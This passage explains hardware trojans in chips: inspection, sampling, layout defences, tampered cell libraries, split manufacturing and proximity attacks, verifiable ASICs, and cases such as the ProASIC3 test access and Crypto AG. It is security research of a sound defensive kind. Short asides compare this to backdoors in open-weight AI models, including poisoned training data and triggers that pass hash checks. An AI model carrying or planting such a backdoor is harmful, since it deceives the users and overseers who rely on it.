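A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, reported that dopant types are visible after all. They used passive voltage contrast, an existing fault-finding technique in which contacts above differently doped silicon appear brighter or darker under an electron beam. The layout file specifies the dopants as well as the wiring, so a buyer who can see the dopants can check them against the design.

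Sugawara and colleagues disproved the claim that electron microscopes can't see dopant changes. But they examined a test chip built on the same principle as the 2013 trojan, not the trojan itself, and detecting the effect on a test chip is easier than checking every transistor on a large chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect that uniformly high-quality dopant-sensitive images of a whole chip would be costly and difficult to obtain. The Bochum images weren't dopant-sensitive, so the inspection could have missed a dopant trojan.

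The technique is gradually getting easier to use. EDFA describes a way of taking apart 10-nanometre chips from the back that lets engineers examine some of the doped regions with voltage contrast before removing the wiring.

Chip designers also use misleading cells legitimately, to make their designs harder for competitors to copy. A camouflaged cell looks as if it uses all its inputs but ignores one. Paar describes an encryption circuit that appears normal to someone who reconstructs it from images but leaks its key. The designers had to connect only six signals to dummy inputs, and the circuit was practically the same size as the original. An inspector who has no trustworthy design and must work out a chip's function from images could therefore reconstruct the whole circuit correctly and still misunderstand what it does.

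Nobody knows how often attackers use any of these methods. Paar said in 2022 that nobody had found a true hardware trojan in the wild and that all the examples came from academic research. Perhaps attackers have never built one, or nobody has looked closely enough at the right chips.

### How many chips to destroy

Buyers can't use a chip after this kind of inspection, so they have to inspect a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. How well this works depends on how many of the chips the attacker has altered.

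Suppose a share *p* of a large shipment is altered, the buyer picks *n* chips at random, and the inspection never fails to recognise an altered chip. The probability that all *n* are clean, so that the buyer finds nothing, is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and the buyer destroys ten to inspect them, the chance of missing the attack is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90 per cent.

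| Share of chips altered | Chance of missing the attack with ten chips | Chips needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0% | 1 |
| 25% | 6% | 11 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Imaging 299 copies of the small 28-nanometre chip, at 36 hours each, would take one microscope more than a year. Testing also destroys a large share of a small order. If a military program buys 1,000 chips and ten are altered, it has to destroy about 260 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

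The easiest attacks change the layout file or a mask, which alters every chip, so the buyer needs to examine only one sample if the change is visible. To alter only 1 per cent of the chips, a foundry would have to do something like make a second set of masks and use it for a few wafers. A hostile company could afford that, but an employee with access to the files would struggle to arrange it. If someone swaps a few finished chips during packaging or shipping, the buyer can use power measurements instead.

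Inspecting more chips doesn't help distinguish cells that look the same. If an inverter looks exactly like a buffer on one chip, it will on every copy. A second chip does help if dust hid an altered cell on the first, because the inspector will probably see that cell on the second.

X-rays can image a chip without destroying it, so a buyer could, in principle, check every chip instead of a sample and then install the ones that passed. The *Nanolaminography dataset*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, contains three-dimensional X-ray images of a chip. The imaging technique can distinguish details smaller than 20 nanometres over large volumes, and the researchers mention chip security as one use.

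This is still far from practical. Dorschel and colleagues point out that X-ray imaging with enough detail has so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, while infrared imaging shows less detail. A buyer might book time at a synchrotron for a few important chips, but not for a whole shipment.

### Leaving no room for a trojan

Since inspection is slow and incomplete, designers have also tried to make layouts harder to alter. To add a trojan, an attacker needs empty space for the extra cells and free tracks for their wires. A tightly packed chip has less of both, and some earlier studies concluded that a full enough chip left no way to insert a trojan.

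In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) tested layout defenses against trojans in a contest. Four teams totalling 23 designers spent about 3,240 hours protecting the layouts of six encryption circuits, using an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Three specialists spent about 1,080 hours on the attack and prepared 36 trojans that would leak secrets, corrupt data or waste power.

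The organisers didn't let the defenders pack the gaps with fillers, because an attacker can delete them. Instead, the teams shrank the chips, moved cells closer together and added working parts. The best team removed every gap of 20 or more adjacent free places from one of the hardest circuits to protect. But no team used up all the free space and wiring tracks on any circuit, and a completely full layout is impractical to build.

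The attackers used standard software for making late corrections to a design. At its most aggressive setting, the software removed unnecessary parts, shrank oversized ones and moved others to make room. With this setting, the attackers fit every trojan into every protected layout. But most of the resulting layouts broke the geometric rules for manufacturing, and even one violation can be enough for a factory to reject a layout.

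The number of usable results is therefore more informative. The attackers tried the 36 trojans on the layouts of the three best teams, 108 combinations in all. The contest methods produced only one layout without violations of any kind, but improved methods that the attackers developed afterwards produced 18, nine of them from the winning team's layouts. Each attempt took tens of minutes. The attackers could also have repaired some of the other layouts by hand, so a patient attacker would probably succeed more often than one time in six.

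The defences still helped because they forced the attackers to rearrange the chip. Someone who later compared that chip with the original layout would find many displaced cells as well as the trojan. The contest didn't include a microscope inspection, but the Bochum team found all 16 added cells in its experiment, even at 28 nanometres. A tightly packed layout probably works best when the buyer also plans to inspect the chips.

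Packing the layout doesn't prevent swaps between lookalike cells, which need no extra space or wiring. To protect against both attacks, a designer has to pack the layout and avoid the lookalike cells.

### When the foundry supplies the reference

In most of this work, the buyer trusts its own layout file. But designers usually assemble that file from standard cells, and the cell library often comes from the foundry. If the foundry has tampered with the library, the file the buyer checks the chip against may contain the tampering too.

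The Bochum method has a related weakness because it takes its reference picture of each cell type from the chip under inspection. This works as long as the attacker has altered only a few cells of that type. If the foundry had altered every copy, they would all match the altered reference.

Two papers from July 2026 examine tampered libraries. *LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the foundry supplies a buffer cell with a small, disconnected addition. The customer designs its chip with this cell, and the library's figures for size, power and delay already include the addition. The foundry connects the addition during manufacture. Measurements of the finished chip differ little from what the customer expects, because the customer's expectations are based on the foundry's figures.

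Dharavath and colleagues trained four kinds of machine-learning model to recognise the affected designs, and the models were right only 24 to 40 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the attack is hard to detect, but it is weak evidence, because the low scores probably have more to do with the test than with the trojan. The models had to choose between two answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and reversing the worst model's answers would have been right about 76 per cent of the time. The models were also given only a few overall figures for each design, such as its area and power use.

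In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) put both the trigger and the payload inside library cells. They tried this on four designs of 1,990 to 160,756 gates. In the largest, 20 altered cells increased the area by 0.05 per cent. Random tests with up to 100,000 inputs, MERO's tests for rare signals, machine-learning detectors and a formal comparison of netlists all failed to find the trojans.

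These methods failed largely because a netlist doesn't show what is inside each cell. The clean and infected designs had the same netlist, so software that examines only the netlist couldn't tell them apart. The researchers didn't report trying power measurements or a microscope.

Microscope inspection would probably give different results for the two attacks. In the first, the foundry makes a connection that isn't in the customer's layout, so a careful comparison that included the wiring could reveal it. In the second, the foundry's altered cell may already be in the layout file, in which case the chip would match the file and the comparison would not reveal the trojan.

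A company that adapts an open-weight model is in a similar position. It can compare its later copies with the weights it first downloaded and find every number that has changed, but this comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the download.

Dharavath and colleagues suggest that chip buyers check a cell library by comparing each cell's circuit diagram with its layout and recalculating its speed and power use with trusted tools. A library usually has only hundreds of cell types, even if the finished chip has hundreds of millions of cells, so engineers could examine each type closely and reuse the results for later designs. But they would need the full internal layout of every cell, which foundries don't give to every designer.

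## Dividing a chip between makers, and checking one maker's chip with another's

A foundry can study a chip's whole layout before the buyer can inspect the finished chip under a microscope. Split manufacturing withholds part of the layout, so that an attacker at the foundry doesn't know where to put a trojan. Other methods let the foundry make the whole chip, even though it may contain a trojan, and use a second chip from a different maker to check it.

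### Where the cut falls

A foundry builds a chip from the bottom up, first the transistors and then up to a dozen layers of metal wiring. The lowest wires are the thinnest and mostly make short connections. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry that the buyer doesn't trust makes the transistors and the lowest wiring. A trusted factory with older equipment then adds the upper wiring to the same wafers.

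Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed split manufacturing to DARPA in about 2006, according to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, later built the Trusted Integrated Chips program around it. IARPA planned to divide production after the first or second metal layer, according to *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011), a briefing for possible contractors. The offshore foundry would use 15 to 25 masks, and a secure US factory would use one to eight.

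The offshore foundry then sees what *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) calls a "sea of largely unconnected gates". If an attacker there wanted to copy the encryption key from the military radio's chip, the full layout would let them trace the wires to the storage elements that hold it. The lower layers alone show thousands of similar storage elements, so the attacker can't tell which ones hold the key or which signals would make a good trigger.

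Some sabotage doesn't require this knowledge, so split manufacturing mainly protects against targeted trojans. For example, the foundry could still thin the lower wires so that radios wear out early.

A lower cut hides more wires but requires a more advanced trusted factory. Polla pointed out that the first metal layer is as fine as the transistors, so a factory would need almost the same equipment as the advanced foundry to add it. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022) gives examples for a 45-nanometre chip. A cut after the third layer requires a plant like GlobalFoundries' 110-nanometre one, which cost $1.4 billion. A cut after the sixth requires only a 350-nanometre plant, though one such plant cost $1.3 billion.

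A low cut also splits some ready-made blocks. Memory blocks typically use four or five metal layers, so designers have to rework them, but the vendor may not reveal enough of the layout to make this possible.

Polla described a more radical version in which the foundry makes a uniform grid of transistors and the trusted factory's wiring determines what they do. The foundry would learn nothing about the design from the grid, which would also be easier to inspect for trojans. But the resulting chips would be considerably worse than chips laid out for their purpose.

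### What IARPA's program built

IARPA wanted chips that performed as well as the best commercial ones, with "near 100% assurance" that they contained no malicious circuits. Polla planned a four-year program that would begin with a 130-nanometre process and reach about 22 nanometres. IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* page lists seven main contractors, including Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon Vision Systems.

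Perez and Pagliarini describe test chips that Vaidyanathan and colleagues made with a 130-nanometre process. GlobalFoundries in Singapore served as the untrusted foundry, and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, added the upper wiring. One design was a small memory for image processing. In tests of ten chips, it ran as fast as a conventionally made version, took up 75 per cent of the area and used 88 per cent of the power. It was smaller and used less power because the team designed the memory in a new way, which it hadn't used for the conventional version. The team's other design, a converter from digital to analogue signals, performed the same as its conventionally made version, within measurement error.

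Another team split the manufacture of an FPGA in a 65-nanometre process, and later work reached 28 nanometres. Across the demonstrations that Perez and Pagliarini reviewed, almost no chips were faulty and performance fell by about 5 per cent.

Two factories can therefore make one working chip between them. These measurements covered speed, area, power and faults, but not whether the first factory could still place a useful trojan, which depends on how much it can work out about the missing wires.

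### How placement gives the wiring away

Suppose the cut leaves ten loose outputs and ten loose inputs, and each output connects to a different input. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to pair them. An attacker with no other information would have less than a one in 3 million chance of guessing the whole arrangement.

But placement software is designed to put connected cells close together, because short wires save area, power and time. The attacker can therefore ignore distant pairs. Each input can take only one wire, so if each output has only two inputs near enough to be plausible, at most 32 of the 3,628,800 pairings remain.

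Researchers call this a proximity attack. The lower layers contain other clues too:

- A cut wire often points towards its destination.
- An output can drive only a limited number of inputs.
- A very long connection would make the chip too slow for its clock.
- Ordinary logic almost never feeds back into itself in a loop, so the attacker can rule out pairings that would create one.

Someone at the foundry is well placed to use these clues. The foundry knows its own process and often supplies the cell library, so it can easily turn the lower layers back into a partial netlist.

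### Why the published results conflict

Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri published the first proximity attack in 2013, and it correctly matched an average of 96 per cent of the cut wires. But their largest circuit had only 3,513 gates, and the attack relied on designs that engineers had divided into separate blocks with few wires between them. Most modern designs don't keep those divisions in the layout.

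Wang and colleagues published an attack in 2016 that used more of the clues and didn't need the blocks. Magaña, Shi and Davoodi tried several attacks on much larger circuits in *Are proximity attacks a threat to the security of split manufacturing* (2016). Perez and Pagliarini collected the figures in the table, and those for Wang's attack come from a 2018 version of Wang's work.

| Attack | Gates in the circuit | Cut wires matched correctly |
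|---|---|---|
| Rajendran, design divided into blocks | 3,513 | 94% |
| Rajendran, no blocks | 3,513 | 42% |
| Wang, no blocks | 3,513 | 93% |
| Rajendran, no blocks | 94,249 | under 1% |
| Wang, no blocks | 94,249 | 17% |
| Magaña, best of four methods | 847,000 | 5% |

Perez and Pagliarini concluded that the security of split manufacturing was still under debate, because some studies reported nearly perfect recovery and others very little. They blamed the lack of common test circuits and measures. Many studies used a set of small circuits from the 1980s chosen for comparing factory tests, none of which does encryption.

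Much of the conflict disappears when the results are sorted by circuit size. Attacks that work on circuits of a few thousand gates match few wires on a circuit of nearly a million, and production chips are larger. This favours the defender, but the percentage of matched wires isn't a very good measure of the danger from trojans.

A pirate who wants to copy the chip needs nearly every wire. If each of 100 guesses independently has a 96 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 1.7 per cent. But an attacker who wants to leak a key may need only a handful of wires. Magaña and colleagues' attacks rarely identified the right connection outright, though one of them produced a short list of candidates that included it 82 per cent of the time. An attacker could study the candidates further or attach a trojan to several of them. Perez and Pagliarini also note that if the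 same block appears many times on a chip, working out one copy may reveal the rest.

The attacker may also know more than these tests assume. In some studies, the foundry already has the complete netlist and only needs to work out which gate is which. Perez and Pagliarini consider this unrealistic, because anyone who could steal the netlist could probably steal the full layout too. But the foundry could have a netlist without stealing it if the designer used a published processor core or a block that the foundry supplied. It could then look for that block's pattern among the unconnected gates.

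A working copy of the chip helps an attacker even more. In 2019 Chen and colleagues used one to check their guesses and recovered the correct logic of every circuit they tried, the largest with about 190,000 gates. Perez and Pagliarini reply that military and space chips aren't for sale. An enemy might still capture a radio, take its chip apart and read the upper wiring directly. Split manufacturing therefore protects a chip less in production runs made after the first copies leave friendly hands.

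### What the defences cost

Designers can make the wiring harder to guess by moving cells or by moving more wires above the cut. Several research groups tried this on the same 3,513-gate circuit.

| Defence | Wires matched before | Wires matched after | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the connection points of blocks | 94% | 91% | not given |
| Place all the cells at random | 13% | under 1% | sometimes up to 600% |
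| Group cells so that connected ones lie apart | 13% | 2 to 4% | under 10% |
| Move selected wires above the cut | 98% | 0% | 17% more area, 9% more power |

Without a defence, the attackers' success on this one circuit ranged from 13 to 98 per cent, depending on the attack, the layout and the height of the cut. A reader therefore can't rank the defences by the "after" column alone.

How well swapping connection points works also depends on the attacker's aim. Rajendran's group chose swaps so that a copy built from the attacker's guesses would get about half its output bits wrong, making it useless to a pirate. But 91 per cent of the guesses were still right, so someone looking for a few particular wires would usually find them.

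The match rates and the 10 per cent limit come from Perez and Pagliarini, and the other figures for random placement and grouping come from *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues, 2017). Random placement removes the link between distance and connection, but it makes the wires very long. The 600 per cent is the largest increase that Sengupta and colleagues report in power, delay, area or wire length. Grouping gives most of the benefit with much smaller increases, but it helps less when the cut is higher. On average, it reduced the attack's success by a factor of 5.3 with a cut after the first metal layer, but only 1.7 with a cut after the third.

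In 2013, Imeson and colleagues designed a defence specifically against trojans. They assumed that the foundry had the whole netlist, and moved wires above the cut until every gate looked the same as at least *k* − 1 others. If *k* is 48, an attacker who wants to alter one gate has to guess which of at least 48 it is, or alter them all. On a small test circuit, this level of protection required moving every wire above the cut and increased the total wire length by 477 per cent.

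These defences, apart from Imeson's, have no mathematical guarantee, so a better attack might defeat them. Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2019) tried to provide a guarantee in an earlier paper also called *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*. They added gates that make the circuit work properly only if each gate receives the right constant, a 0 or a 1. The 128 constants come through wires above the cut, from tiny cells that the designers place at random. An attacker then can't infer the constants from distance or the other known clues, and would have to guess among 2<sup>128</sup> combinations.

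The proof covers an attacker who wants to recover the chip's complete function. It doesn't rule out a trojan that taps one storage element, because the attacker may be able to find that element without knowing any of the constants. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a foundry could alter the masks to disable the added gates, and suggests other checks to detect this.

### Why production chips don't use it

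As of late 2026, no company or military program appears to have announced a production chip made by split manufacturing, though a secret program could exist. In 2020, Perez and Pagliarini explained the lack of interest. Two foundries that normally compete would need compatible processes, and one would have to be willing to hand over unfinished wafers and the other to complete them. An alliance between IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries might have made this easier, but it had already ended. Because these chips aren't mass-produced, nobody knows how many would be faulty at full scale.

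Needing a trusted factory for the wiring is probably an even larger obstacle. The buyer has to pay for a plant that costs over a billion dollars and still relies on a foundry it distrusts to make the transistors. The US military already had accredited factories for older processes, and for newer ones it has used commercial foundries and Intel.

The 2022 paper proposes a cheaper method in which the foundry makes the whole chip, including the gates that need secret constants, and a trusted packaging firm supplies the constants through wires in the package. A packaging plant can cost as little as $50 million.

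Researchers have also split production between separate chips rather than between layers of one chip. Many advanced products now combine several small dies, called chiplets, on a silicon base called an interposer, which carries the wires between them. In the German project Tech-for-Trust, which ran from April 2022 to March 2025, partners including Bosch and Audi worked on assembling such systems in Germany from parts made by different factories. Fraunhofer IZM, one of the research institutes involved, calls this split manufacturing too, because no supplier learns what the whole system does. The project produced demonstrators, but the institute says standards and design rules for such systems don't yet exist.

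Hiding the wires between chiplets protects less than hiding the wires inside them, because the maker of a complete encryption chiplet can see all of its logic, including where it stores the key.

Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, therefore propose an interposer that also controls messages between the chiplets. A trusted domestic factory could make it with a 65- or 90-nanometre process. Every message has to pass through circuits in the interposer, which block any request for memory the sender isn't allowed to use. The interposer also labels each message with its true sender, so one chiplet can't send messages under another's identity. In tests on a design with 64 processor cores, one set of these checks slowed programs by about 4 per cent on average.

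This works without knowing what is inside a chiplet, so it suits a buyer of finished parts. But the interposer checks only where messages go and whether they contain certain forbidden values. If a chiplet is allowed to use the encryption key and is designed to encrypt badly, its messages will pass these checks. To catch that, the buyer has to check the chiplet's results.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

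*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes Zebra, a system in which an untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, the prover, which has to prove each answer to a slower trusted chip, the verifier. Zebra aims to make checking a result take less work than repeating the computation. Repeating it on a trusted processor would be the simplest check, but if that processor could keep up, the buyer wouldn't need the fast chip.

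The two chips treat the computation as layers of additions and multiplications, with all numbers reduced to their remainders after division by a large prime. The verifier then cross-examines the prover:

1. The prover returns its answer. The verifier treats the answer as the values of a polynomial and works out that polynomial's value at a random point.
2. Through a series of further random questions, the verifier turns the claim about the last layer into a claim about the layer before it.
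3. It continues backwards until it reaches a claim about the original inputs, which it can check for itself.

A prover that has given a wrong answer has to support it with a false polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so checking a random point almost always exposes the difference. The prover can give another false answer to hide the first, but the next random question will probably expose that one.

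If the computation has *d* layers of *G* gates each, *m* outputs and a prime *p*, the chance that a wrong answer survives is less than

(log₂ *m* + 5 × *d* × log₂ *G*) / *p*

with the first logarithm rounded up. For 20 layers of 1,024 gates, 1,024 outputs and a prime near 2<sup>61</sup>, that is about one in 2 million billion. The limit holds whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has. The buyer doesn't have to guess the trigger, and a trojan that has stayed dormant for years gets no advantage when it finally changes an answer.

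In earlier systems, however, producing a proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation alone, and usually over 10 million times as much. Wahby and colleagues saw that a large enough technology gap between factories could make up for this. Their example was India, whose domestic factories used an 800-nanometre process. Measured by chip area multiplied by energy use, that process was 100 million times worse than the state of the art.

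They wrote a complete hardware design for both chips and estimated its performance through modelling and measurement. The two chips together beat a single trusted chip only if the untrusted chip's manufacturing process was more than a decade ahead and the computation could be naturally expressed as tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. On the number theoretic transform, an operation common in cryptography and signal processing, Zebra was about as good as the trusted chip for 1,024 values and two to three times better for larger inputs. It was about twice as good at running several hundred simultaneous calculations on elliptic curves, which some encryption methods use.

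These comparisons leave out some of the work that verification requires. The verifier needs fresh data that a trusted machine has prepared in advance, so someone has to deliver a loaded hard drive from time to time. Preparing the data for one run takes about as much work as the computation itself. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in a later paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, that the original calculations ignored this preparation. Wahby and colleagues also describe the overhead of verification as very high compared with simply trusting the fast chip.

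Zebra also protects only the correctness of the answers. A trojan can still stop the prover from working, and the radio would then stop even though the verifier detects the failure. A trojan could also leak the key through a radio signal or the prover's power use while the answers remain correct. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the prover is shielded and can communicate only with the verifier.

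Above all, the buyer must be able to state exactly what the chip should compute, as is possible with an encryption formula. For an AI model, a similar proof could show that a cloud company had run a particular set of weights correctly. But if the publisher had trained a backdoor into those weights, the backdoored answer would still pass the check. Only proofs about the training itself could help against such a backdoor.

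### The same function from several makers

Buyers can avoid the overhead of proofs by ordering the same function from two foundries and running the chips side by side. A small trusted circuit compares the outputs and raises an alarm or shuts the system down if they differ. With three chips, the circuit can accept the majority output and the system can keep running. Each chip runs at full speed, but the buyer pays for every extra set of masks and chips, and for the extra power.

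Comparing chips from two foundries fails if the foundries collude, because both chips can then give the same wrong answer. Wahby and colleagues considered this a real possibility in 2016. They counted only 13 top-end foundries, in five countries, and expected four to make chips at 14 nanometres or below. A government with power over two foundries could also order both to insert the same trojan.

Chips built from the same design also share any trojan in that design, even if the foundries have had no contact with each other. A buyer who distrusts the designers as well needs separate designs, preferably made with different third-party circuit blocks and design software.

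The function must also have one right answer for each input. Two uncompromised encryption chips with the same key and message can be made to agree exactly, but two uncompromised random number generators should almost never agree. The radio could instead combine the generators' outputs by flipping a bit of the first wherever the second has a 1. The result is unpredictable if either generator is uncompromised, provided the compromised one can't receive the other's output before producing its own.

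Dividing a secret among chips can stop any one of them from leaking it, which comparing their outputs doesn't do. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) deals with building secure cryptographic hardware from untrusted components. In one general approach, several chips each hold a share of a key and work together to sign or decrypt a message. If the scheme needs every share, a trojan in one chip can't leak the whole key because that chip never has it, so the makers would again have to collude to expose it.

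Someone who uses open-weight models could ask two publishers' models the same question and compare the answers, but models without backdoors often answer differently too, so two different programs for the same task are weak evidence of a backdoor. Comparison is more useful for questions with short, definite answers, such as whether a transaction breaks a stated rule. Even then, both models can have the same backdoor without the publishers colluding, if both were trained on the same poisoned text from the internet or on answers from the same third model.

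## Chips bought as finished products, where the buyer has no design

Most chips in military equipment are off-the-shelf parts. The 72 per cent figure given earlier dates from 2014, and *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 report that puts the share at about 98 per cent. The two figures may count different things, so they don't necessarily show an increase. Either way, the military has no clean design for most of its chips, so it has to judge how likely the maker is to have hidden something, mainly from what makers have done in the past.

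### Undocumented access in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA that the American company Actel, later part of Microsemi, sold for military and industrial use. Anyone who could read a buyer's configuration out of the chip could copy the design or search it for weaknesses. Actel claimed in its documentation that reading the configuration out was impossible because the chip had no circuit for it.

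Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported that it did have one. They had no design to work from, so they investigated the chip through its test port, the connection that engineers use to program and test it:

1. They generated programming files with Actel's own software and learned from them which commands the port normally receives.
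2. They tried the other possible commands and measured how much data each one accepted. Many undocumented commands accepted more than a single bit, which meant the chip was using them.
3. They measured the chip's power use while it carried out these commands, and found one that required a secret 128-bit key.
4. They worked out the key in parts. The power use changed slightly when a guess was correct, so they didn't have to try all 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities.
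5. They used the key to unlock more functions, then worked out which control settings let them read the configuration.

The researchers found the key in about a day with their own patented measuring technique, and estimated that ordinary equipment would have needed 2,000 years. They could even recover the configuration from an erased chip, so an enemy who captures a weapon might still learn its design after the weapon wipes its chips. The same key worked on every ProASIC3 and on three related product families, and no software update can remove the access from existing chips.

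Microsemi first said that it could not "confirm or deny" the claim, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. On 31 May 2012 it denied that the chip had any "designed feature" for getting around the user's security (Evertiq, *Microsemi refutes researcher claims*, 2012). *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a longer statement in which the company acknowledged an internal test facility but said that it was disabled in all shipped chips. The company also said that nobody could enter the facility on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode, and that customers could choose a setting that blocked access even with the passcode.

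The researchers replied that the passcode protected the test facility only if the customer also set a special fuse, which the company hadn't told customers about. They could also extract the passcode, and they said the strictest setting was vulnerable to other attacks. Errata Security (2012), a blog that called both sides dishonest, pointed out that Microsemi had ignored the main issue, which was that the researchers had read back the configuration after the company had said this was impossible.

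The two sides also meant different things by "backdoor". Skorobogatov and Woods used a dictionary definition, an undocumented way to get access to a system or its data, which covers the test facility whatever its purpose. They found traces of the access in Actel's design software and argued that it was therefore deliberate. But engineers also build test facilities deliberately, so this doesn't show that anyone meant to spy on customers. Skorobogatov and Woods acknowledged in their conference slides that an outsider can't tell a trojan, a backdoor and an undocumented test feature apart. Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had confirmed that the access was the factory test interface.

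Many news reports blamed the Chinese factory that supposedly made the chip. Skorobogatov denies ever blaming the factory, and the traces in the design software suggest that Actel's own designers added the access. A critic whom Schneier quotes also thought it highly improbable that a factory could have added such a complex function.

The experiment is good evidence of a serious weakness and incorrect documentation, but not of sabotage. The researchers also had a commercial interest, since Woods worked for the company that owned the measuring technique. Still, they were able to find a hidden function without a golden reference because the test port accepts a limited set of commands and Actel had made a specific claim that they could check. The same search would probably miss a trojan that responds to ordinary data instead of test commands.

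### The accusations against Supermicro and Nvidia

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server circuit boards sold by Supermicro, an American company that used factories in China. It said the altered boards had reached US government agencies and almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine relied on anonymous sources and didn't produce an altered board.

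Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report and called for a retraction. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine samples of its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the report and published a follow-up in 2021.

The denials alone don't settle the matter, because the companies had customers to lose and governments sometimes keep such discoveries secret. But an extra part on a circuit board is much easier to find than a few extra cells inside a chip. An engineer can compare the board with its design or X-ray it, and many owners of these boards had a strong reason to look. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board in eight years, so the report's main claim is probably wrong. Even if it were right, the spies would have added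 a part to a board at an assembly plant, without any foundry having to alter a chip.

In 2025 China was the buyer worried about backdoors. Nvidia had designed the H20, an AI processor, to comply with US limits on exports to China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and to supply documents. It said that US lawmakers wanted advanced chips to include location tracking, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that adding such features would help hackers and hostile states.

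The regulator published no technical evidence. The American proposals concerned what future chips should contain, so they are weak evidence about the H20. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, because it wanted its companies to use Chinese processors. But Nvidia had no practical way to prove that the H20 had no hidden functions. Even with the complete design, Chinese engineers would have had to search tens of billions of transistors for such functions and then check that the finished chips matched the design.

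### Crypto AG, a maker that weakened its own product

The best documented case of a company weakening its own genuine product is that of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. The Crypto Museum, which advised the journalists who exposed the operation, dates the joint ownership from 12 June 1970. The CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994. The company was sold in 2018, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020), so the secret ownership lasted about 48 years.

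The CIA and the NSA used this control to influence the company's hiring, design its technology, weaken its encryption and direct its sales, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the Daily Herald. More than 120 countries bought the company's machines, DW reported. In the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign communications that US codebreakers processed came from these machines, according to a CIA history quoted by Daily Sabah (2020).

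A customer would have had trouble noticing the weakness. A rigged machine turned a message into apparent nonsense, and the receiver's machine turned it back correctly. The rigged machine was also a genuine new Crypto AG machine, as labeled. Testers had no rare trigger to look for, because the encryption was weaker all the time. To find the problem, someone about as skilled as the agencies that had weakened the encryption method would have had to study it mathematically.

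Crypto AG sold secure versions of its machines to Switzerland and the NATO countries, and less secure versions of the same machines to everyone else. A customer with the weaker version would have found no difference between two of its own machines, but comparing one with a NATO country's machine might have revealed the fraud.

The publisher of an open-weight model can't vary its product so easily. Users in different countries can compare hashes, so they would notice if they received different files under the same name. The publisher would have to put the backdoor in every copy and use the trigger to select its victims.

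People had long suspected Crypto AG. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote that the rigging was hardly news but the details were new. They came from a classified CIA history of the operation obtained by the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, which published their findings with the Swiss broadcaster SRF in February 2020. Customers' tests had not produced this proof in 48 years, and it became public only through a leak.

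The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) then investigated. It found that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had benefited from the arrangement. SecurityWeek reported that the service didn't inform the Swiss government until late 2019. GPDel (2020) criticised the service for playing down the case even then.

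### Has a foundry ever inserted a trojan?

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a foundry inserting a trojan into a customer's chip. The ProASIC3 access apparently came from the chip's designer, and Crypto AG's owners weakened its products through the company itself.

Other attackers have tampered with equipment without altering a chip's circuits. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described how NSA staff intercepted routers and servers during shipping and installed altered firmware, the software built into a device. The pagers and walkie-talkies that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 contained hidden explosives, and the attackers had no need to change a chip's logic. Hasan and colleagues nonetheless cite the explosions as a sign of the growing threat from trojans.

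These cases fit the 2023 panel's ranking of wafer fabrication among the less risky stages. An attacker who can buy the company, intercept a parcel or replace some software may have little reason to recruit a foundry. A foundry would also risk its whole business if a customer discovered a trojan.

There could be other reasons why no cases have been confirmed. Very few buyers take chips apart to look for trojans, and ordinary tests seldom trigger them. An inspector who finds something odd may be unable to tell whether it is a trojan, a mistake or a test feature, as with the ProASIC3. A government that identifies a trojan may keep quiet to hide its detection methods or to feed the attacker false information. The Swiss service kept what it knew about Crypto AG from the public for more than 25 years.

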